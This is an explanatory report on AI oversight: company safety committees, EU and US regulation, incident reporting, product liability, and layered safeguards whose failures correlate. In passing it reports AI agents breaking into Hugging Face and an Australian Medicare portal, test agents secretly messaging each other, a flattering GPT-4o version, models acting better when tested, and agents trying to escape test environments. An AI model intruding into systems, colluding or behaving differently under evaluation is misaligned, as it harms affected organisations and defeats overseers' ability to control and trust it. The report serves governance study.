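| Axon's AI ethics board (2018–2022) | Advice only | Axon |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can require safety measures, including a halt to a release | The board of OpenAI's non-profit |
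| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the company's directors; its full rules are unpublished | The trustees, who elect their successors |

Google announced its council of eight outside experts on 26 March 2019 and planned four meetings that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

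Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had a more serious ethics board. In 2019 it advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 the board considered a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers and voted eight to four against it. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to develop Taser drones for schools. The board objected publicly, Smith paused the project within days, and nine of the 12 members resigned.

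The Axon case supports both sides of the argument about advisory boards. The members could not stop the announcement, but because they had studied the idea for a year, they could explain at once why they opposed it, which made the plan harder to defend. But their influence lasted only as long as the company chose to listen. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras with face recognition.

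### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the change, lists what OpenAI conceded in return. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the non-profit that controls the company, and it can require measures including a halt to a release. In safety decisions, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' income.

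The committee has delayed releases. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), its chair, the Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter, would not say whether it had ever done so. In May 2026, Kolter testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. Kolter also said that the company had not pushed back. The public still does not know which models these were or what the committee was worried about.

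The committee's part in a later delay is unclear. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns among the company's researchers and does not mention the committee.

A veto over releases is also little help against harm that happens before release. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing. OpenAI's staff had noticed in May that supposedly separate agents were exchanging messages, and on 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that the test did not have to be stopped. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee, which could have acted only if someone had.

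The committee depends heavily on the company for information. When OpenAI made the committee independent, it said company leaders would brief the members on safety tests for major releases. They work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have staff of their own. Most of the non-profit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they oversee decisions they helped to make. *OpenAI Report Card*, by critics of the company, counts only two exceptions among 11 directors, Kolter and Paul Christiano. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the board and the committee in September 2026.

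Employees can tell a committee what managers leave out, if they dare to. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI fired them, three safety researchers wrote to the committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI denies punishing them for their views and says they mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Whoever is right about the dismissals, employees who are unsure what they may say will probably tell the committee less.

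### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The main power of Anthropic's trust is to choose four of the company's seven directors. The trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions. They hold no shares in the company, and Anthropic (2026) describes them as independent of its management and investors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can also block important decisions, but that its rules remain secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it could block a release.

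In late 2026 the trust had one empty seat. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the four trustees as Stubbs, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the head of a global health charity and the head of a security think tank. The fifth trustee had left in August to become an Anthropic executive. He may have served impartially until then, but a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason not to annoy it.

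One of the trust's four board seats was also empty, and that single vacancy left it without a majority. The board had three directors from the trust and three elected by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the chief executive breaks ties, so Amodei would have decided any matter on which the two groups disagreed.

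Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the trust will still elect most of the board, while the seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on certain other matters. This arrangement protects the company from impatient investors, but not the public from a mistake by the founders. The board also has a two-member safety and risk committee. Neither the trust nor this committee is publicly known to have stopped or delayed a release.

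Shareholders may also be able to overrule the trustees. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company has not published the size of that majority.

### The powers a committee needs

The case for committees is that they make people answer awkward questions while a plan is still easy to change, and that they record the reasons for decisions. For example, a committee could have asked why some of OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about the version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

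Critics reply that a committee without information or a veto mostly shields the company from criticism. A company can announce a board of distinguished people, tell them little and still benefit from their reputations. Green objects to human oversight of algorithms on similar grounds, arguing that a weak safeguard can lead people to accept a bad system. Christiano seems aware of the danger, writing in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that joining is not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

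Both arguments are sound, and the cases suggest what separates a useful committee from a decorative one:

- Staff must bring certain decisions to it, including internal use of new models, before they carry them out.
- It has its own staff, can question any employee in private and can order further tests.
- It can stop a project, and management cannot overrule it.
- The people it supervises cannot dismiss its members or offer them jobs soon afterwards.
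- It publishes its decisions and reasons, after a delay if security requires one.

None of the four company bodies is publicly known to meet all of these conditions. The White House accord's plan for independent board committees on compliance also leaves open whether those committees would meet them.

Formal powers may still fail in a crisis. OpenAI's non-profit board had the authority to dismiss Altman as chief executive, and did so on 17 November 2023. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board. A committee that blocks a valuable model could face similar pressure, so it needs reasons it can explain publicly and supporters outside the company.

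### What a favourable review shows

A favourable review provides procedural assurance. It shows that certain people considered certain documents and did not object strongly enough to stop the project. It can show no more about the system than the evidence the committee saw. A committee can provide stronger assurance only by demanding better tests or changes to the system, as Kolter's committee did when it asked for more data.

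An approval is also more reassuring if the committee rejects a larger share of harmful projects. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed projects would do serious harm, and a committee rejects half of these and 5% of the harmless ones. It approves 905 projects, of which 50 are harmful, so the share of harmful projects falls from 10% before review to about 5.5% among those approved. If it rejects only a tenth of the harmful projects, the share among those approved is still about 9.5%. Nobody has published such rejection rates for any of the AI committees described here.

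An organisation could estimate them by sending its committee some proposals with known serious flaws, as the GAO did with its imaginary gel. The members would have to agree to such tests in advance.

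## Government approval, incident reports and liability

A committee inside a company has only the powers the company gives it, whereas a law applies whether or not the company agrees. Governments have three main legal remedies for dangerous products. They can require approval before sale, make companies report incidents, and let injured people claim compensation.

### Medical-device clearance

Most AI medical devices get the FDA's permission through 510(k) clearance. The maker chooses a similar device already on the market, known as the predicate, and must show that its own device has the same purpose and is at least as safe and effective. FDA staff read the test results, can ask for more, and refuse clearance if the comparison fails. The riskiest devices need full approval instead, which usually requires clinical trials.

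The weakness of clearance is that it compares a device with an existing one, called its predicate, which may have had little testing. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger traced these comparisons in a 2023 study for *The Lancet Digital Health* and found that more than a third of the AI devices descended from predicates with no AI in them. A cleared device can also serve as the next maker's predicate, so small losses in performance could in principle add up, as they did in the simulations of bio-creep.

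Still, an official who doesn't work for the maker reviews the evidence and can refuse clearance. The FDA also publishes a summary of each decision, though it is often short. Clearance does not help a patient whom the device later harms.

### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act also requires a check before sale, called a conformity assessment, but for most high-risk systems the developer carries it out alone. For example, a company can sell a program that ranks job applicants without any official examining it first. The company checks its own quality management against the Act and compares the program's technical documentation with the rules on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. It then confirms that it developed the program as documented, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and enters the program in an EU database.

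Independent assessors, called notified bodies, review some systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data. They also review products, such as many medical devices, that already needed an outside assessment under older laws.

Self-assessment can prevent harm if compiling the file leads a developer to find a fault. It helps much less with a fault the developer has already overlooked, because the same people are likely to overlook it again. The file stays with the company unless an authority asks for it, so the public learns little from the assessment.

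Even these duties do not apply yet. An amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay also covers the human oversight rules in Article 14.

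The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. The Act asks for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard would turn such words into requirements a company can check. A company that follows an official standard is also presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management (European Parliament's *AI Act* gives the timeline).

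Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and complains that the amendment only delayed its requirements. The delay is defensible, since developers can hardly follow standards that nobody has written, but it lets a company sell an unassessed hiring program for 16 months longer than the original law allowed.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

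Separate rules cover large language models, and developers do not need permission to release them. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The European Commission's AI Office took on its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents and test a model itself or through experts it appoints. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

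These powers can stop a harm from continuing, but they mostly apply after a release. They would be weakest for a model whose weights people have already downloaded. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so lawyers can dispute whether it covers an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test.

### Amodei's proposal

The United States has no federal law of this kind. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most capable models.

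*AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes a proposal under which developers would have to assess each leading model when they start to train it or use it internally, instead of waiting until release, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for dangers in biology, cyber-security, national security and loss of control. The government could block a training run as well as a release. To control the pace of development, an agency would stop a model that passed a set level of ability without matching safeguards. Parekh calls the combination close to a licence to train.

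The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitors, so that assessment alone would have taken longer than the voluntary wait. A 60-day wait would allow time for the assessment and for fixing the problems it found.

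This plan would close the main gap in the European rules, because it covers models that only the developer's staff use. But it relies on tests to show whether a model has passed the threshold, so a model could get permission because under-elicitation or evaluation awareness made it seem less capable than it was.

### Sacks's objections

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but businesses that make many small custom models cannot. Safety advocates usually reply, VandeHei and Allen note, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download and alter them.

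Sacks also attacks the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in Anthropic's earlier draft bill. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* attributes to him an estimate that this is about 100 times below the computing used for leading models. A rough calculation supports part of his complaint. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. At the same rate, 10²⁷ operations cost about $1.4 billion.

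The most limited audit that Brundage and colleagues describe costs $300,000 to $600,000. That would add about 2% to 4% to the startup's bill and almost nothing to the large company's. An audit of this size would burden small firms more, as Sacks says, but it would not keep them out of the market. Embedded evaluators might do so, but a law could require them only for the largest developers.

Sacks would rather leave the matter to product liability and market pressure, and told the companies to slow down on their own if they wished (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei, by contrast, asks for regulation "*in addition to* existing product liability rules" and says that obeying it should not shield a company from claims (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

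### Anthropic's draft bill and the burden of proof

Safety advocates objected to Anthropic's ideas for the opposite reason. In June, the company had asked Congress to require independent tests and to give the government power to block dangerous models (Quartz, 2026). In October, *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted from these proposals. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026).

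According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report imminent risks within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

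Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's bill might have made a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Hashim compares the bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, proposed by members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. A June draft of their proposal required audits by licensed organisations and set a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If an auditor found a product too dangerous to release, an attorney general could ask a court to block it.

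The word "imminent" is important because it determines whether a model can be sold when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a developer has seen no dangerous answer in 10,000 prompts. Rare failures are still possible, so the developer cannot show that the model is safe, but neither can the government show that disaster is imminent. Anthropic's draft would allow the sale, while a rule requiring the developer to prove safety would block it.

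The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide is a famous case of the second rule at work. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, repeatedly turned down the sedative because the company's evidence of safety was too weak. Nobody had yet shown that the drug damaged unborn children. It harmed about 10,000 of them in the countries that allowed it. The same caution delays good products, and that harm is harder to see because nobody can name the people an unavailable treatment would have saved.

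A high threshold also guards against abuse, because an official who can block any model on a vague suspicion could use that power against a company the government dislikes. In his November plan, Amodei asks for a defined procedure to avoid arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company promised changes (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

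Amodei's essay answers several of the critics' points. Its proposal would let the government stop training runs and would leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas. But the proposal is an outline, and Congress had passed nothing by early December.

### Who must report an incident

Incident reports are meant to reveal a fault in time to prevent another incident, though they come too late to protect the people in the first one. Existing laws differ in who must report and how quickly.

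| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (rules start in December 2027) | The developer | The authority in the country where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of vital infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The developer | The Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
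| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of such models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

California's 24-hour warning goes to whichever public safety agency is best placed to act. The state keeps individual reports confidential and will publish an anonymized summary each year starting in 2027.

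Definitions of an incident vary even more than the deadlines. The EU's includes death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. SB 53's is much narrower. It covers stolen weights or loss of control, if either results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

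### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

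The American rules would probably not have helped. Nobody died or suffered physical injury, so SB 53 would have required a report only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in the way just described. That report would have gone to California officials, with no duty to tell Australia. The New York law had not taken effect. A European authority might have treated a similar breach as a violation of data protection rights, but only if it had happened in the EU.

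A short deadline may not be enough either, because all these deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware of the incident. A company that looks less closely at its logs can therefore report later without breaking the law. Privacy laws usually put the duty on the organisation that holds the data, but that organisation can't report an intruder it hasn't noticed. A rule for this case would require the developer to monitor its agents closely enough to detect when one enters a system without permission, and to tell the affected organisation directly, whether or not anybody is hurt.

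### Missing reports on medical devices

Even a long-established reporting duty can miss problems with medical devices. American makers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined these reports for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of them.

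So few products probably account for almost all the reported harm because people rarely recognise an AI error as a device failure. A patient will complain if a glucose meter shows an impossible number, but when software fails to mark a tumour, the doctor may miss it too, and nobody connects it with the software when it is found a year later. Epic's sepsis model missed most cases at Michigan, which became clear only when a study compared its alerts with the hospital's records. Systems whose errors look like bad luck need regular comparisons like this as well as incident reports.

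In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025) studied 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They linked 60 of them to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. The FDA had therefore authorised devices with faults that soon became apparent. The other 890 devices may be sound, or they may have faults that go unnoticed.

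### Why pilots report their mistakes

Aviation has done much better, and its best-known reporting system began with a failure to pass on a warning. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

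The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first tried to collect incident reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over in 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong, and NASA removes the names before it shares the report. The FAA generally waives the penalty if the pilot files within ten days and the violation was unintentional, was not criminal and did not lead to an accident. NASA has received more than two million reports.

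The system works because people who report gain something, the agency that receives the reports has no power to punish, and the warnings reach other crews. It operates alongside strict duties to report accidents and independent investigations that use flight recorders. NASA warns that the report totals cannot measure how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary.

An AI version could collect reports of near misses from engineers at every developer, such as an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment. Leniency would need limits so that a company could not escape a penalty for the Medicare breach by reporting it, and confidentiality must not keep the victims from finding out. AI developers may also be more reluctant than airlines to share reports, because a description of a failure can reveal how an unreleased model works.

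### Europe's new product liability rules

Liability applies last, after someone has suffered harm and sues for compensation. It can still prevent harm indirectly, since a company that expects to pay has a reason to take care. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI.

Liability under the directive is strict. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. Under Amodei's milder version, companies would pay for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care".

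A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Suppose an insulin app gives good advice when bought but then learns from the patient's records to recommend dangerous doses. Under the older rules, the maker could have argued that the defect did not exist when the app was sold. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing update that remains under the maker's control.

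In many countries, a maker can also still avoid paying by showing that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence could excuse much surprising behaviour in learning systems. For example, a developer whose model began to produce violent responses after training on insecure code could plausibly have used it before Betley and colleagues published their results on this effect, but would find it much harder to use now.

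The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of private property or data. It does not cover discrimination or a mere breach of privacy. An applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring program, or a patient whose records an agent reads, has to rely on other laws.

### Proving what caused the harm

Causation is often the hardest part of a claim to prove. Suppose doctors miss 10 tumours per 1,000 patients without software and 15 per 1,000 with a faulty program. The program causes five extra misses, but nobody can tell which five. For each of the 15 patients, the chance that the program caused the miss is 5/15, or one in three. A court that asks whether the program more probably than not caused the harm will reject all 15 claims, so the maker pays nothing.

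If the program were worse and caused 11 extra misses, the chance that it caused any one patient's miss would be 11/21, just over one half. All 21 patients could then win, including the ten whose tumours the doctors would have missed anyway. The rule therefore sets damages too low for moderate faults and too high for severe ones, at least when statistics are the only evidence.

Chatbots further complicate liability because a person usually acts on the answer. The company can then argue that a decision by the user or a criminal caused the harm.

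Under the directive, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case, and the court presumes a defect if the maker refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, and the maker must then disprove it. Disclosure can reveal internal tests that no regulator asked for, though companies may keep them from the public by settling early.

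### Harms too large to pay for

A company cannot pay more than it has. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses how this limit weakens the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million. A safety measure that costs $500 million and removes the risk would leave society $500 million better off on average, but the company $400 million worse off. This is a strong reason to doubt Sacks's view that liability can replace approval, at least for catastrophes.

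The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), suggests extra damages for near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could easily have been disasters. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $90 billion more harm than the company could pay for. If there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, an extra $90 million for each near miss would make the company's average payments equal the average harm. The figure of 1,000 would be difficult for a court to estimate because no such catastrophe has ever happened.

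Weil also favours compulsory insurance. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents may inspect a developer and charge less for safer practice, so insurance can reveal and reduce risk as well as pay for harm. But many insurers are moving away from covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, has drafted an "absolute" exclusion of AI from some kinds of policy.

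Insurers have a sound reason for this caution. If 10,000 businesses each have a separate 1% chance of losing $1 million, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and will almost never need more than $130 million to pay them. If all 10,000 use the same model, and a failure would hit them all at once, the average loss is still $100 million, but the insurer faces a 1% chance of owing $10 billion.

Nuclear power has the same problem, and the United States handles it by law. Each plant must carry $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident causes more damage than that, all the operators contribute to a shared fund of about $16 billion. The shared fund also gives each operator a reason to care how its competitors run their reactors. AI developers could form a similar pool, but the nuclear law limits the industry's liability to roughly the size of the fund, and Congress has to decide who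 pays for any damage beyond it.

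## Layers of protection and safety cases

Every remedy described so far misses something, so developers combine them. A company may test a model before release, filter its answers, monitor its use and invite outside evaluators, hoping that one layer will catch what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind also relies on it. The psychologist James Reason compared such layers to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. The amount of protection therefore depends on how often all the layers miss the same problem.

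### Why three layers may be little better than two

Suppose that each of three layers misses 10% of harmful cases, and that the misses are independent, meaning that a case that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of harmful cases get past all three.

Now suppose that 5% of harmful cases get past every layer, perhaps because they are unlike anything the designers considered. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so testing the layers one at a time gives the same results as before. But 5,000 of the 100,000 cases now get through all three. Each layer also misses 5,000 of the remaining 95,000, or about 5.3%. If those misses are independent, all three layers miss 0.053³, or about 0.015%, of the 95,000, which is 14 cases. The total is 5,014 cases, or about 5%, fifty times the figure for independent layers.

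Two such layers would let through 5.3% of harmful cases, and a hundred would still let through 5%. Even if only one harmful case in 1,000 defeats every layer, three layers let through almost 0.2%, about twice as many as if the layers failed independently.

A common-cause failure occurs when one weakness makes several safeguards fail together. Evaluation awareness could cause one. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, the developer's and the outside evaluator's results may both be wrong, and so may the conclusions of a committee that relies on them.

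### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions, and taking the majority answer. Their calculations assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

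Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether an imaginary anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students did not discuss the work with one another. Once each program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. Chance would usually move the count by only about 11 in either direction, so Knight and Leveson confidently rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

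Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle at one of them. The angle is 180 degrees if that point is between the other two and zero if it is at one end, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. All the shared faults in their preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities, so using two universities did not prevent shared faults.

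The experiment covered one problem and used fairly short programs, written mostly by people with little professional experience. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some supporters of the technique had described their work inaccurately. They had said only that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Butler and Finelli point out that testing cannot establish independence for extremely low failure rates.

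In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of them failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many agents made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

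Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, and the average group of three failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but not those that at least two of the three shared. These results support using several versions, but they refute the usual calculation of reliability, which assumes that the versions fail independently. Under that assumption, the average group would have failed less than once in the million cases.

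### Whether AI safeguards fail together

Developers often have one language model check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept shares p and q of false claims, the share that both accept is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if they are independent. For two checkers that each accept 10% of false claims, the share that both accept is 1% plus 9% times ρ, which is 4.2% when ρ is 0.36 and 3.3% when ρ is 0.26.

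In the experiment, 15 open models judged whether statements were true, and the researchers used probes to read these judgements from the models' internal signals. Errors had an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9%, compared with 9.8% for the same family), and with another type of probe it was slightly higher. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families. A company that replaces its checker with one from another developer may gain nothing if the new checker is less accurate.

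Voting among models has similar limits. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 95% of the time.

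In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, this share fell to 24%. Varying the instructions to the models made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest a program must accept. This is discouraging because a second layer is most useful in difficult cases.

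The evidence conflicts on whether better models will share fewer errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answer, but Nogueira and colleagues found that the strongest models' failures were more distinctive. Both results could be correct, because the first study measured matching answers to multiple-choice questions and the second measured failures on the same test inputs.

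Dung and Mai asked the same question about methods for making AI systems safe in the first place. They judged seven methods against seven conditions that could make a method fail, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. Three relatively cheap methods, which use ratings from people, ratings from another AI, and supervision of a strong model by a weaker one, could all fail under the same five conditions. Six of the seven methods could fail if good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

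Some pairs of techniques looked more complementary. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model but could fail if the two systems collude. Adjusting a model's internal signals has roughly the opposite strengths. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It consists of reasoned judgements rather than measurements, so it is best read as a list of possible shared weaknesses for experiments to check.

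### What makes layers more diverse

The three runway monitors that Dario and colleagues compared missed errors almost independently, probably because one examined the aircraft's position, another the picture, and the third the network's internal numbers. Separately, they missed 77%, 80% and 80% of the network's errors. Together they missed 52%, close to the 49% expected if their misses were fully independent. However, their false alarms also add up when the monitors are combined.

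Layers can differ in the information they use, how they work and who runs them. For an AI agent, a company might combine a monitor that reads the agent's commands, access controls that keep it out of certain files, and an outside team that examines the results. The agent might fool the monitor with a convincing lie, but the access controls would still block it from those files. But if all three layers depend on the same logs, a logging fault could disable much of the protection.

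A weak layer can be worth adding if it tends to miss different cases from the other layers. In the earlier example, if a fourth layer has the same weakness as the other three, 5% of cases still get past every layer. If it instead misses 30% of cases overall, and also 30% of those the other three miss, the figure falls to 1.5%. Dung and Mai therefore argue that research should often favour a less reliable method with unusual weaknesses over a better one that fails in the same conditions as existing methods.

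Designers of critical hardware build in diversity deliberately, by looking for causes that could make several parts fail together and changing the design to remove them. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a system, two of which were meant to be spares. An AI developer could similarly list everything its safeguards have in common, such as training data, suppliers, logs and staff, and work out which layers would fail if each item did.

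The developer can also test the layers together by sending the same harmful cases through all of them. If none of about 3,000 cases gets through, the 3/n bound gives 95% confidence that the combined miss rate is below 0.1% for cases of that kind. Testing each layer separately cannot show this, however many cases the developer uses.

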